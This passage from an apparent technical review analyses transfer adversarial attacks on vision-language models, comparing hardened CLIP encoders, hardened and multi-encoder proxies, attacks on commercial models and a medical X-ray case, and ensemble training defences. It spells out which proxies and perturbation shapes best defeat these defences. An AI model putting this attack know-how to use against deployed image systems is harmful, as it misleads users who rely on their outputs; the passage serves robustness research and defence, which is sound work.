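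The proxy and the target have different language models and connecting parts, but they share a CLIP encoder, and even the hardened encoders are briefly fine-tuned copies of it. This similarity favours the attacker and leaves the defence a lot of damage to prevent. Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that an attacker can fool even a closed VLM if it contains a public encoder, whatever its language model.

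These attacks depend mainly on the encoder, even though the attacker computed them through the whole VLM. In the rows where source and target are both LLaVA, the target with a FARE encoder has the same language model and connecting layer as the undefended LLaVA on which the attacker built the images. Changing the encoder alone raises its score from 3.1 to 105.3. In the OpenFlamingo-to-LLaVA test with original CLIP, the two models share only the encoder, and the attack still causes most of the drop in score.

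*VEAttack* (2025), which presents an attack on the encoder alone, tracks how far the encoder's vectors for different parts of a picture move as the attack proceeds. When the attacker computes the perturbation on ordinary CLIP and shows the picture to a FARE encoder, the vectors hardly move. The paper's explanation is that the perturbations are small and specific to CLIP, and that the hardened encoder filters them out. FARE has no separate filter, so the filtering must mean that training made the encoder respond less to such patterns.

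Merely changing the encoder's weights is unlikely to explain the nearly complete failure to transfer. Attacks that Zhang and colleagues computed on CLIP also worked, though less often, on VLMs with quite different encoders. A good control would be an encoder fine-tuned for the same time on unperturbed images with TeCoA's labels, but Schlarmann and colleagues did not test one.

### Why attacked images can score above clean ones

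With FARE trained at 4/255, LLaVA's CIDEr score is 108.8 on images perturbed to attack OpenFlamingo and 102.4 on clean ones. The attack did not improve the captions. Schlarmann and colleagues computed clean scores on all the available COCO images and attacked scores on a random sample of 500. CIDEr varies a lot from picture to picture, so the average over 500 can easily be several points away from the average over the full set. In the usual implementation, the weights CIDEr gives to rare word sequences also change with the set of images.

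*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) used samples of 500 for clean scores as well. It reports 126.5 for undefended LLaVA and 117.3 for LLaVA with FARE, 11 and 15 points above the scores from the full set. Other details of the two set-ups may differ, but the excesses of four to seven points in the first table are clearly not meaningful.

A small loss could be hidden in the same way. Each hardened OpenFlamingo scores 4 to 8 points lower on images built on LLaVA than on images built on undefended OpenFlamingo. If both sets contain the same 500 photographs, the LLaVA images do slightly more harm. Schlarmann and colleagues write that the transfer attack is "no longer successful". That is fair given how much it damages undefended models, but their results are still consistent with a loss of a few points.

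The test in *Robust-LLaVA* is better suited to finding small losses because the clean and attacked samples are the same size. Malik and colleagues generated adversarial images on LLaVA with the original CLIP and tested them on LLaVA with FARE trained at 4/255. The target scored 117.3 on clean images, 117.4 on transferred images at 4/255, and 114.1 at 8/255, twice the budget in FARE's training. Doubling the perturbation therefore lowered the score by about three points, although the proxy and target shared a language model, which should have helped the attacker.

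They ran the same test on VQAv2, where accuracy with FARE went from 66.6% on clean images to 66.5% at 4/255 and 66.3% at 8/255. This is weaker evidence because the perturbed images weren't very harmful even to the proxy. Its accuracy on them was 33.4%, while the full white-box attack elsewhere in the paper reduced it to 0.5%.

### How much easier this is than a white-box attack

LLaVA with FARE trained at 4/255 has a caption score of 108.8 on images perturbed against OpenFlamingo and 40.9 when the attacker has its weights. With TeCoA at the same training budget, the scores are 93.5 and 35.3. The perturbation budget is 4/255 throughout, so the difference comes from what the attacker knows. An attacker with the target's weights removes more than half of the caption score, but one without them or something similar does almost no damage.

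A transfer test this easy can't distinguish a strong defence from a moderate one. Malik and colleagues also tested LLaVA with a much larger encoder, trained from the start on perturbed images using web-scale data. Under white-box attack at 4/255, this version scored 76.6 on COCO, more than twice FARE's 35.1, but neither model lost anything measurable on images from the undefended proxy.

The four hardened encoders in the first table also rank in the same order on transferred images as on clean ones, for both LLaVA and OpenFlamingo: FARE at 2/255, FARE at 4/255, TeCoA at 2/255, TeCoA at 4/255. Once an encoder blocks the attack, its score depends only on how well it handles ordinary images.

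Transfer tests also reverse the usual advice about the training budget. Under white-box attack at 4/255, LLaVA with FARE scores higher with an encoder trained at 4/255 (40.9) than with one trained at 2/255 (31.0). On transferred images, the encoder trained at 2/255 scores higher, 115.9 to 108.8, because lighter training does less harm to ordinary captions. A developer worried only about undefended proxies should choose the lighter training, and perhaps something lighter still, but this assumes attackers won't find a better proxy, such as another hardened encoder.

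### A second set of results, with weaker protection

Wang and colleagues repeated the exchange between LLaVA and OpenFlamingo in their 2026 paper on DAFT. They used two captioning datasets and four sets of questions, and trained all encoders and ran all attacks at a budget of 4/255. They report only averages for the transferred images. The table shows the OpenFlamingo-to-LLaVA direction and LLaVA's clean and white-box averages from elsewhere in the paper. Caption scores are CIDEr points and question scores are percentages.

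| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, transferred | Captions, white-box | Questions, clean | Questions, transferred | Questions, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 102.4 | 29.6 | 3.1 | 55.3 | 43.0 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA | 64.7 | 55.0 | 20.9 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 21.3 |
| PMG-AFT | 66.1 | 57.5 | 20.0 | 42.5 | 44.7 | 20.9 |
| FARE | 82.7 | 64.8 | 30.6 | 48.1 | 47.5 | 23.6 |
| DAFT | 80.8 | 65.4 | 32.7 | 47.5 | 48.1 | 24.5 |

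Hardening helps here too, but it only partly protects captioning. LLaVA with FARE drops from 82.7 to 64.8, a loss of 22% from its clean score, whereas the two earlier studies found no clear drop.

In the other direction, from LLaVA to OpenFlamingo, undefended OpenFlamingo averages 10.2 on captioning and OpenFlamingo with FARE averages 35.5. Wang and colleagues give no clean scores for OpenFlamingo, but Schlarmann and colleagues report a clean average of 62.8 on the same two captioning datasets with their own FARE encoder. That figure is probably a reasonable substitute, because the two groups' FARE encoders give LLaVA almost the same clean average (82.7 and 82.0). If it is, OpenFlamingo with FARE loses over 40% of its caption score to the transferred images.

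DAFT has the highest transferred score in every comparison. It leads FARE by 4.0 points on OpenFlamingo's captions and by 0.6 on LLaVA's, though the LLaVA lead is too small to mean much with samples of this size. On OpenFlamingo's transferred captions, TeCoA scores 22.6 and PMG-AFT scores 34.3, a gap that looks odd because the two are only 0.3 points apart under white-box attack. Wang and colleagues do not comment on it.

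### Which encoder the proxy carried

The DAFT paper doesn't specify which encoder the proxy used. Wang and colleagues write that they attacked one full VLM and tested the resulting images on the other. The proxy could have had either of two encoders, and the meaning of the results depends heavily on which one it was.

The proxy may have used the original CLIP encoder in every row, as in the earlier tests. If so, FARE fails to block much of an attack that both other studies found harmless to it. The DAFT researchers retrained FARE on COCO images instead of ImageNet, but nothing here suggests that this weakened the encoder. LLaVA with their FARE encoder scores 45.2 on COCO under white-box attack at 4/255, against 40.9 in the original FARE paper, though the attacks were not identical.

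Alternatively, the proxy may have used the same encoder as the target in each row, so that the attacker built the FARE row's images on OpenFlamingo with FARE. The attacker would then have the target's exact encoder and lack only its language model and connecting layer. Against such a strong attacker, 64.8 is a rather good result for the defence, since LLaVA keeps 78% of its clean caption score. But under this reading, the hardened rows would not measure transfer from an undefended proxy, and each row would use a different set of images.

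The second possibility fits the caption results better, because it explains why FARE loses so much here and nothing in the other studies. The question results don't settle which possibility is right. Hardened versions of LLaVA lose almost nothing on questions, as expected with an undefended proxy, but the question images transferred poorly in general, and even undefended LLaVA kept 43.0 of its 55.3 points. The second possibility still seems more likely, and until someone confirms the set-up, these results are poor evidence that FARE is vulnerable to images transferred from an undefended proxy.

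### Resisting an attack and scoring higher under it

On transferred question images, LLaVA answers 43.0% correctly with original CLIP and 43.6% with TeCoA. The attack lowers undefended LLaVA's accuracy by 12.3 points but causes no measurable loss with TeCoA, which scores 43.0% on clean images. The two models score similarly under attack because TeCoA's fine-tuning had already lowered clean accuracy by the same 12.3 points.

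Write *C* for a clean score and *T* for a transferred score, with the subscript *u* for the undefended model and *h* for the hardened one. The hardened model's advantage under attack is then

$$T_h - T_u = \big[(C_u - T_u) - (C_h - T_h)\big] - (C_u - C_h)$$

The term in square brackets is the damage the defence prevents, which is the undefended model's loss under attack minus the hardened model's loss. The last term is how much the defence lowers the score on clean images. For TeCoA on questions, the defence prevents 12.3 − (−0.6) = 12.9 points of damage and lowers the clean score by 12.3, for a net advantage of 0.6 points. The next table applies this calculation to all four hardened encoders, using the DAFT paper's LLaVA scores.

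| Encoder | Captions: damage prevented | Captions: clean cost | Captions: advantage | Questions: damage prevented | Questions: clean cost | Questions: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 63.1 | 37.7 | 25.4 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 0.6 |
| PMG-AFT | 64.2 | 36.3 | 27.9 | 14.5 | 12.8 | 1.7 |
| FARE | 54.9 | 19.7 | 35.2 | 11.7 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| DAFT | 57.4 | 21.6 | 35.8 | 12.9 | 7.8 | 5.1 |

On captions, TeCoA and PMG-AFT prevent more damage than FARE and DAFT but score lower under attack, because FARE and DAFT lose only a little over half as much performance on clean images. Wang and colleagues describe DAFT as more robust than TeCoA to transferred attacks based on scores under attack, but for captions in this direction, DAFT's entire lead comes from its better performance on clean images.

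Damage prevented is not a fair measure by itself either. A model with low clean accuracy has fewer points to lose, and the useless encoder that gives every image the same vector would count as preventing all the damage. By this measure, PMG-AFT prevented 14.5 points of damage from an attack that did 12.3, because it happened to score 2.2 points higher on the attacked images than on the clean ones. A study should therefore report clean and transferred scores for both models, because neither difference can be calculated from the transferred scores alone.

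A defense also has less to gain on question answering than on captioning. In the OpenFlamingo-to-LLaVA test, the transferred images reduced undefended LLaVA's caption score by 71% but its question score by only 22%. With so little damage to prevent on questions, almost any loss on clean images cancels the benefit. The question images may have transferred less well because a model can often answer a short question, such as whether a picture shows a dog, from the wording or a rough impression of the picture, while a caption has to get several things right at once. A white-box attack still defeats undefended LLaVA on both tasks.

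### What a better-prepared attacker might do

Schlarmann and colleagues did not try very hard to make their attack images transfer. They built the images to break the proxy with as little computation as possible, and stopped working on a COCO image once the proxy's caption scored below 10. An undefended proxy reaches that point easily, so many of the images probably received only the first stage of the attack, which takes the least computation. An attacker who wanted to fool a different model would have no reason to stop there. More steps on the same proxy might only fit the perturbation more closely to that proxy, but the attacker could also vary the picture during the calculation or compute the perturbation on several proxies together.

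All three sets of transfer results come from untargeted attacks. Targeted attacks would probably succeed less often against the hardened models, since Schlarmann and colleagues' targeted attacks on encoders trained at 4/255 failed even with full access to the weights.

The choice of VLMs is a bigger limitation. Many newer VLMs use their own encoders instead of CLIP's. Zhang and colleagues list InternViT in InternVL3, MoonViT in Kimi-VL, and an encoder in Qwen2.5-VL that processes images at their original resolution. A developer could apply FARE's loss to any of these encoders, but the three transfer studies tested it only on CLIP. An attack from ordinary CLIP would be weaker against these VLMs even without the defence, so the defence would have less damage to prevent but might reduce performance on clean images just as much.

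## Transfer tests with hardened, multiple and newer proxies

Hardened VLMs lose almost no performance when an attacker perturbs images using ordinary CLIP as the proxy. Attackers can also download a hardened encoder to use as the proxy, combine dozens of encoders, or allow larger pixel changes. Of these, the hardened proxy weakens the defence most.

### Images built on hardened encoders

*VEAttack* perturbed COCO images on three versions of one encoder: the original CLIP, TeCoA and FARE. It then tested each set of images on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, with each of the three encoders installed in turn. The attack uses only the encoder and turns the patch vectors away from their original directions, while the losses in TeCoA and FARE cover only the summary vector. The perturbation limit was 8/255, twice the 4/255 used to train both hardened encoders. The table gives CIDEr scores.

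| Proxy | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE | OpenFlamingo with CLIP | OpenFlamingo with TeCoA | OpenFlamingo with FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 | 79.7 | 66.9 | 74.1 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 | 3.6 | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 17.7 | 20.8 | 22.6 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 | 26.3 | 42.7 | 36.4 |

LLaVA with FARE scores 100.4 against images built on ordinary CLIP, so doubling the budget does not break the protection by itself. It scores 25.1 against images built on TeCoA, which means the attacker has removed three quarters of the caption score without using FARE's weights.

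Hardening gives LLaVA almost no advantage on those images. The undefended model scores 22.1 on them, only 3.0 points less than the model with FARE. FARE prevents 16.1 points of damage but lowers the clean score by 13.1 points, which offsets most of the benefit.

The TeCoA images seem to do about as much harm as an attack with full access to the target. When Wang and colleagues attacked the whole of LLaVA with their own FARE encoder at 8/255, its COCO score fell to 28.3. The attacks and the FARE encoders differ between the two studies, so the comparison is only rough.

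Surprisingly, LLaVA with FARE scores much lower on images built on TeCoA (25.1) than on images built on FARE itself (48.6). Both sets stay within the same perturbation budget, so the attack on FARE failed to find perturbations that do much more harm. This may be because FARE was trained against a very similar attack and resists that kind of search particularly well, while TeCoA was trained against attacks on class labels. Given these scores, a developer can't assume that attacking the target's own encoder gives the lowest score a transferred image could produce.

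The table has no results for hardened proxies at 4/255, the budget the defences were designed for. The damage is probably smaller at that budget, since even a white-box attack by Schlarmann and colleagues at 4/255 left LLaVA with FARE at a score of 40.9. The DAFT paper's transfer tests between LLaVA and OpenFlamingo may fill part of the gap. If the proxy in those tests used the same hardened encoder as the target, which seems likely, LLaVA with FARE lost 22% of its average caption score to attacks from a hardened proxy at 4/255.

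Some averages in the text of *VEAttack* do not match these scores. For images perturbed against the same encoder being tested, the text reports average improvements over ordinary CLIP of 42.9 points for FARE and 39.3 for TeCoA, but the table's scores give 38.9 and 19.4.

### How an encoder-only attack reaches the caption

An attacker who works on the encoder alone can't check that a changed vector produces a changed caption. The *VEAttack* researchers offer a partial guarantee for VLMs whose connecting layer is a single matrix *W*. If the attack changes the encoder's vectors by Δ, then

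$$\|W\Delta\| \ge \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta\|$$

where σ<sub>min</sub>(*W*), the smallest singular value, is the lowest factor by which *W* can scale the length of a vector. They measured about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5, so a change of length 10 in the encoder's output would become a change of at least 5.97 in the language model's input.

The bound applies only up to the language model's input and doesn't cover how the language model responds. It also doesn't strictly apply to LLaVA-1.5, which replaced the single matrix with two layers and a nonlinear step between them. In practice, though, an attacker with a suitable encoder doesn't need the rest of a VLM. On Flickr30k at 4/255, adding the language model to the attack only lowered LLaVA's score from 6.3 to 5.4 and took nearly four times as long.

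### Why hardened proxies transfer better

*VEAttack* attributes its results to the features an attacker has to change. A hardened encoder no longer responds to the faint patterns that fool ordinary CLIP. To move its vectors, the attacker must change features that carry the picture's meaning, which other models also use.

Their measurements of how far the patch vectors move are meant to support this. In ordinary CLIP, images built on FARE moved the vectors further than images built on CLIP itself. But the larger movement did less damage to the captions, with undefended LLaVA scoring 38.7 on the FARE images and 3.7 on the CLIP images. This evidence is weak because the distance that vectors move is a poor measure of harm.

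Perturbations might transfer between TeCoA and FARE because both are fine-tuned copies of the same encoder, rather than because hardening exposes features that all models share. Tests on less closely related encoders help to separate these explanations. The researchers showed images perturbed using the same three proxies, with a budget of 16/255, to three undefended models: MiniGPT-4, which uses the image encoder from BLIP-2; mPLUG-Owl2, which has its own encoder; and Qwen-VL, which uses a much larger version of CLIP.

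| Proxy | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Images built on hardened proxies do more damage to every target. Images built on CLIP lower mPLUG-Owl2's score by about 6%, while images built on FARE, a hardened proxy, lower it by 33%. A closer relationship between proxy and target can't explain this, because FARE is no more closely related to mPLUG-Owl2's encoder than CLIP is.

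The same thing happens in image-text retrieval, where a model finds the caption for a picture or the picture for a caption. The researchers used the same attack and changed only the proxy, from CLIP to FARE. On ALBEF, an older image-text model, the share of pictures for which the right caption no longer came first rose from 16.6% to 35.4%. On a version of CLIP with a convolutional encoder, an older type of image network, it rose from 44.1% to 55.2%. DRA, a more elaborate attack designed to transfer between such models, used ordinary CLIP as its proxy and reached 27.8% on ALBEF and 64.9% on the convolutional CLIP. A better proxy can therefore help as much as a better attack, though it helped less on the convolutional CLIP.

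Hardened proxies transfer better, but the most robust encoder is not always the best proxy. Under white-box attack at 4/255, LLaVA keeps a better caption score with FARE than with TeCoA. Yet TeCoA is the more damaging proxy against all six versions of LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, while FARE is slightly more damaging against the other three VLMs. The comparison also includes only two hardened proxies, both trained at 4/255. Testing encoders trained at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 would show whether transfer keeps improving with more hardening or peaks at a moderate level.

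### What public hardened encoders give attackers and defenders

An attacker often won't know which encoder a target uses, but the scores above suggest that an attack can still work without this knowledge. Images built on TeCoA leave LLaVA with 25.3 points or fewer whichever of the three encoders it has. Images built on CLIP are highly effective against the undefended model but ineffective against the other two, so TeCoA is the safer choice for the attacker.

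The target's developer can make the same calculation. If the attacker picks the best of the three proxies each time, LLaVA's caption score is 3.7 with ordinary CLIP, 25.3 with TeCoA and 25.1 with FARE. Hardening is still the better choice, but a score of 25 is far below the 102.4 that the same model gets on clean images, and most of those captions are probably wrong.

Keeping a hardened encoder private would help only a little. Images perturbed using TeCoA succeeded against FARE, so an attacker doesn't need the target's exact weights if a closely related model is public. Hardened versions of CLIP are already public, and even without them, an attacker could make one with about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP, according to Schlarmann and colleagues' estimate for FARE.

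Publishing the encoder also helps defenders, since other developers can install it in their own VLMs and use it to test their defences. At 8/255, LLaVA with FARE loses two points on images built on ordinary CLIP but 77 points on images built on TeCoA. A developer who ran only the first test would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

*VEAttack* calls for encoders that are robust without being good proxies, and for checks inside a VLM that catch altered image vectors before the language model uses them, but it tests neither. A developer might also get more protection by hardening an encoder that doesn't descend from public CLIP. The paper's table can't show how much this would help, because every hardened target in it descends from public CLIP.

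### Combining up to 64 undefended encoders

Attackers can also make their images less dependent on one proxy by using several. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) took this furthest. It computed a universal perturbation, a single pattern that an attacker adds to every image, from pools of 16, 32 and 64 CLIP encoders that differ in architecture, size and training data. Each step uses only part of the pool and favours the encoders that the pattern has fooled least so far. The perturbation budget was 12/255.

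Success is the share of the clean score that the target loses. If a classifier's accuracy drops from 80% to 60%, the loss is 25%. The first column of results below is an average over nine CLIP encoders and eight classification datasets, and the other columns are for captions of COCO images. The pools contain none of the nine test encoders or the encoders that the VLMs' developers fine-tuned.

| Encoders in the pool | CLIP as classifier | OpenFlamingo | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | BLIP-2 |
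|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 34.1% | 9.4% | 12.3% | 18.9% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 39.6% | 21.0% | 23.2% | 44.8% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 47.1% | 24.2% | 24.6% | 52.9% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 53.3% | 29.6% | 28.6% | 64.1% |

Attacks get stronger with more proxy encoders. For classification, most of the gain comes from the first 16, but for captions the damage keeps growing up to 64. The gains are less regular for questions about images. On VizWiz, a set of pictures and questions from blind people, LLaVA's performance drops by 45.6% with 32 encoders and 40.3% with 64.

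The choice of encoders matters as well as their number. With a pool of 16, picking encoders at random at each step gave an average loss of 66.9% for the classifiers, and favouring the hardest to fool gave 69.2%. The gain is small, but it fits the idea that attacks generalise better when they are developed against proxies that resist them.

Huang and colleagues also tested their perturbations on FARE and TeCoA encoders trained at 2/255, using the encoders as classifiers on the same eight datasets. Besides the usual perturbation, which limits the change to each pixel value, they tried two other kinds. One limits the total change across the image, so it can alter a few pixels a lot. The other is a patch that covers a small part of the image and can take any colours.

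| Kind of perturbation | Undefended CLIP (64 proxies) | FARE, 2/255 | TeCoA, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel value bounded | 75.6% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| Total change bounded | 89.7% | 58.3% | 27.0% |
| Patch | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.8% |

The defence holds up well against the pixel-bounded pattern. FARE loses an average of only 13.4% of its accuracy, even though the pattern's budget of 12/255 is six times the one used to train these encoders. The loss varies widely between datasets. It is 1.9% on STL10, a set of everyday objects and animals, and 33.0% on a set of German traffic signs, which look less like the ImageNet photographs FARE was trained on.

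Protection is much weaker when the attacker changes the shape of the perturbation. FARE loses 58.3% when only the total change is bounded, and neither defence protects against patches. Huang and colleagues think this is because the encoders were trained only against attacks that bound the change to each pixel. Patches are easy to see, so they wouldn't suit an attacker who wants to deceive human viewers, but they might suit one who only needs to fool an automated system.

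The first row does not show that hardened encoders are safe from attackers with many proxies. The attack used a universal pattern, which has to work on every image and is therefore much weaker than a perturbation computed for each image separately. Also, none of the 64 encoders in the pool was hardened. In the *VEAttack* test, an attack using a single TeCoA proxy cut the caption score of LLaVA with FARE by 75% at a lower budget. The task and the type of attack differ, but one hardened proxy looks more dangerous than many undefended ones. An attack that computes a separate perturbation for each image on several hardened encoders at once would be a harder test than any of these.

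### How similar the proxy and the target are

With undefended models, transfer depends strongly on how similar the target's encoder is to the proxy. Zhang and colleagues used a single CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14, to perturb Flickr30k images, then had six open VLMs caption them and another VLM judge the captions. The table also gives the average similarity between the caption and the clean image, as measured by several versions of CLIP.

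| Target | Attack success rate | Similarity, clean | Similarity, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 99.8% | 0.319 | 0.190 |
| LLaVA | 55.4% | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| InternVL3 | 41.2% | 0.333 | 0.318 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 39.0% | 0.329 | 0.317 |
| BLIP-2 | 38.6% | 0.314 | 0.297 |
| Kimi-VL | 33.2% | 0.316 | 0.304 |

OpenFlamingo uses the proxy's encoder, and the attack almost always works on it. LLaVA also uses a ViT-L/14 from CLIP, but the attack works only about half the time, possibly because the standard release of LLaVA-1.5 has a version of this encoder that takes larger images and has slightly different weights. The other four VLMs have encoders from elsewhere, and the success rate falls to between 33% and 41%.

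The similarity scores suggest that many of these attacks succeed only partly. On OpenFlamingo, similarity falls by 40%, so the captions are largely unrelated to the picture. On InternVL3, it falls by under 5%, although the judge counted 41% of the attacks as successful. Many of those captions probably get one object or detail wrong and the rest right.

The 8/255 budget in this study is the average limit over all pixels, so some pixels can change by more than that. The attack concentrates its changes on the parts of the picture that the caption mentions. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, a pixel with twice the average importance has a limit of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 8 × 2 = 14.4, in units of 1/255. This may explain some of the advantage over older attacks, the best of which reached 46.0% on LLaVA and 31.6% on InternVL3.

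To explain why transfer between different encoders is hard, Zhang and colleagues compared the parts of a picture that matter most to each model. They took the top 20% of patches for two models and measured the overlap by dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. The overlap between LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14 was 0.112, which is about what chance would produce, since two random sets would share 4% of all patches and together cover 36%, giving 0.111. The overlap rose to 0.223 when the researchers picked the patches that CLIP matched to a written description of the picture. This is still low, but picking patches this way gives the attacker a better idea of where to put the changes.

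Attacks on a whole VLM also lose much of their effect on other models. In the same study, perturbed images made using the whole of BLIP-2 succeeded 84.4% of the time on BLIP-2, but 23% to 28% of the time on LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL. Access to a complete VLM gives the attacker no advantage here over access to a public encoder.

Similarity between two encoders doesn't fully determine transfer, because perturbations can transfer in one direction and fail in the other. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations built on transformer encoders fool convolutional ones, but rarely the reverse. *VEAttack* used the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL as proxies, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The attacks cut those models' own scores to 9.1 and 19.3, but undefended LLaVA still scored 114.5 and 119.4 on the same images, as well as it does on clean ones.

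The researchers suggest that the developers of these VLMs trained each encoder so closely for one system that its weaknesses became specific to that system. As evidence, they show that patch vectors from the three encoders form separate clusters when plotted. This isn't convincing, because each encoder has its own coordinates, so the clusters would separate even if the encoders represented images equivalently. The failed transfers are better evidence, and they suggest that a recent VLM's encoder can be a worse proxy than plain CLIP.

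An unusual encoder therefore gives a target some protection against images built on ordinary CLIP, even without adversarial fine-tuning. At 16/255, images built on CLIP lowered Qwen-VL's caption score by only 5%, while those built on FARE lowered it by 27%. This protection also weakens, then, when the attacker has a hardened proxy.

### Closed systems

Zhang and colleagues tested commercial models with their stronger attack, which varies the picture and uses three versions of CLIP as proxies. It succeeded on 80.0% of captions from GPT-4o, 66.8% from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% from GPT-5.4. Among the open models, only OpenFlamingo, which shares the proxy's encoder, had a higher rate. But the open models faced only one proxy, so the lower rates of the other five do not show that they are more robust than the commercial models. GPT-5.4, by far the newest of the three commercial models, was no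 harder to fool than GPT-4o.

They also had GPT-4.1 diagnose 100 perturbed chest X-rays, choosing between normal lungs, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity. It got 61 wrong. In one case, the perturbation changed its diagnosis from lung opacity, which was correct, to COVID-19, and it gave the wrong answer with high confidence and a list of supporting findings. The researchers note that these two conditions are hard to tell apart, and they give no error rate for the original X-rays, so the attack may have caused far fewer than 61 errors.

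Attackers can also make closed models describe something specific. In *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement*, Huang, Luo and colleagues targeted a chosen sentence with perturbations of up to 16/255, again using three versions of CLIP as proxies. They report success on 96% of images with GPT-4o and 86% with Gemini 2.0. Zhao and colleagues' older method, using one proxy at a time, succeeded on 0% to 6% with the same models. The two attacks also differ in method, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra proxies contributed.

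The success criterion is fairly loose. GPT-4o rated how similar each reply was to the attacker's chosen sentence, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. For the sentence "A luggage cart topped with lots of luggage", one reply described a futuristic blue luggage cart in front of an abstract background, which matches the object but not the scene.

Perturbations of this size can also be visible. *VEAttack* reports obvious texture distortions in images from M-Attack, an earlier targeted attack that Huang, Luo and colleagues ran with the same proxies and budget. The distortions included word-shaped marks in a patch of sky. In total size, M-Attack's changes were about three and a half times as large as VEAttack's.

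Outside researchers can't see the weights of GPT-4o, Gemini or GPT-5.4, so they can't check directly whether the developers fine-tuned the encoders on perturbed images. Open VLMs with FARE or TeCoA lost almost no performance at 8/255 on images perturbed using ordinary CLIP, while the commercial models failed on most images perturbed using three ordinary versions of CLIP. If the commercial developers did harden their encoders, the protection was apparently weaker than FARE's or TeCoA's.

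This inference is uncertain because the commercial models faced a stronger attack than the hardened open models. Running the three-proxy attack on LLaVA with FARE would show the success rate to expect against a model known to be hardened.

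## Training on perturbations taken from proxy models

FARE and TeCoA train an encoder on perturbations computed on that same encoder. A developer who worries mainly about transfer attacks could instead train on images perturbed on another model, since those are what a transfer attacker sends. The target then has to resist only some of the perturbations within the budget, so it might lose less performance on clean images. Nearly all the evidence for this approach comes from image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list and produce no text.

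### Ensemble adversarial training

In 2017, running many PGD steps for every image in a dataset as large as ImageNet was very expensive, so developers often used a single step. A single-step attack computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the whole budget:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Kurakin and colleagues had used a variant of this attack to train Inception v3, an image classifier. The resulting model resisted single-step attacks. Multi-step attacks still fooled it, but they seldom transferred from one model to another, so the researchers expected the model to be safe from transfer attacks.

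*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that this was wrong. At a perturbation budget of 16/256, the hardened model misclassified 26.6% of single-step adversarial images computed on itself and 36.3% of those computed on an undefended Inception v4. An attacker with the model's own weights should do at least as much harm as one without them, so the lower white-box error rate was misleading.

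Training had lowered the loss by weakening the attack. The loss curved sharply around each image, so the gradient there was a poor guide to the harmful directions. When the researchers moved each image a small random distance before computing the gradient, the error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. This fault, called gradient masking, also made the hardened model a poor proxy. Images perturbed using it fooled Inception v4 less often than images perturbed using an undefended Inception v3 (31.1% against 39.2%). *VEAttack* later found that models hardened with TeCoA and FARE were better proxies than undefended ones, probably because both methods train against multi-step attacks, which are harder to weaken in this way.

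Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its perturbations from models other than the one being trained. For each batch, the developer picks either the model in training or one of several finished models, and uses it to perturb half the images. The finished models never change, so the new model can't lower its loss by weakening the perturbations they produce. Tramèr and colleagues tested the trained model on images perturbed using three other networks that they had kept out of training. The table gives error rates for Inception v3.

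| Training | Clean images | Single-step, white-box | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Own perturbations only | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Own and two outside models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Own and three outside models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Training with perturbations from two outside models lowers the worst transfer error by 6.8 points. Adding a third lowers it by only another 0.6 points and raises the white-box error by 13.3 points, because fewer of the training perturbations come from the model being trained. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from separating the attack from the model during training, and that using more varied sources adds little. However, they compared only two or three sources, and all were undefended.

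A larger model trained this way ranked first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 defence competition. The theory behind the method guarantees bounded error only if future attacks are not much stronger, on average, than those used in training, but later attacks were much stronger. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025), images perturbed using an ordinary Inception v3 fooled three ensemble-trained models about 90% to 96% of the time.

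### PubDef: choosing which public models to train against

*PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) defends only against transfer attacks. It assumes that the developer keeps the target model's weights secret. The attacker can download any public model built for the same task and run any known attack on it, but cannot train a model or send the target model a long series of test images.

This gives the attacker a finite list of moves, each pairing a public model with an attack algorithm. In a simple version of the game, the defender trains a separate model against each pair and picks one at random to classify each image. The researchers solved this version for four public models and one attack algorithm, PGD. When both sides play optimally, the defender correctly classifies 73.0% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images.

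The defender does better with one model trained against the whole list. The loss is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, L(\theta, x_i, y)\Big]$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the image perturbed by pair *i* and π<sub>i</sub> is the weight on that pair. In Mądry and colleagues' formula, the developer searches for the worst perturbation of the current model at every step. Here the perturbed images don't depend on θ, so the developer can make them all in advance. With equal weights on the four pairs, a single model scored between 90.4% and 96.3% against each.

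Training against every public model would be expensive, so Sitawarin and colleagues sorted the models into four groups by how their developers had trained them:

- ordinary training
- adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel value
- adversarial training with a limit on the total change to the image
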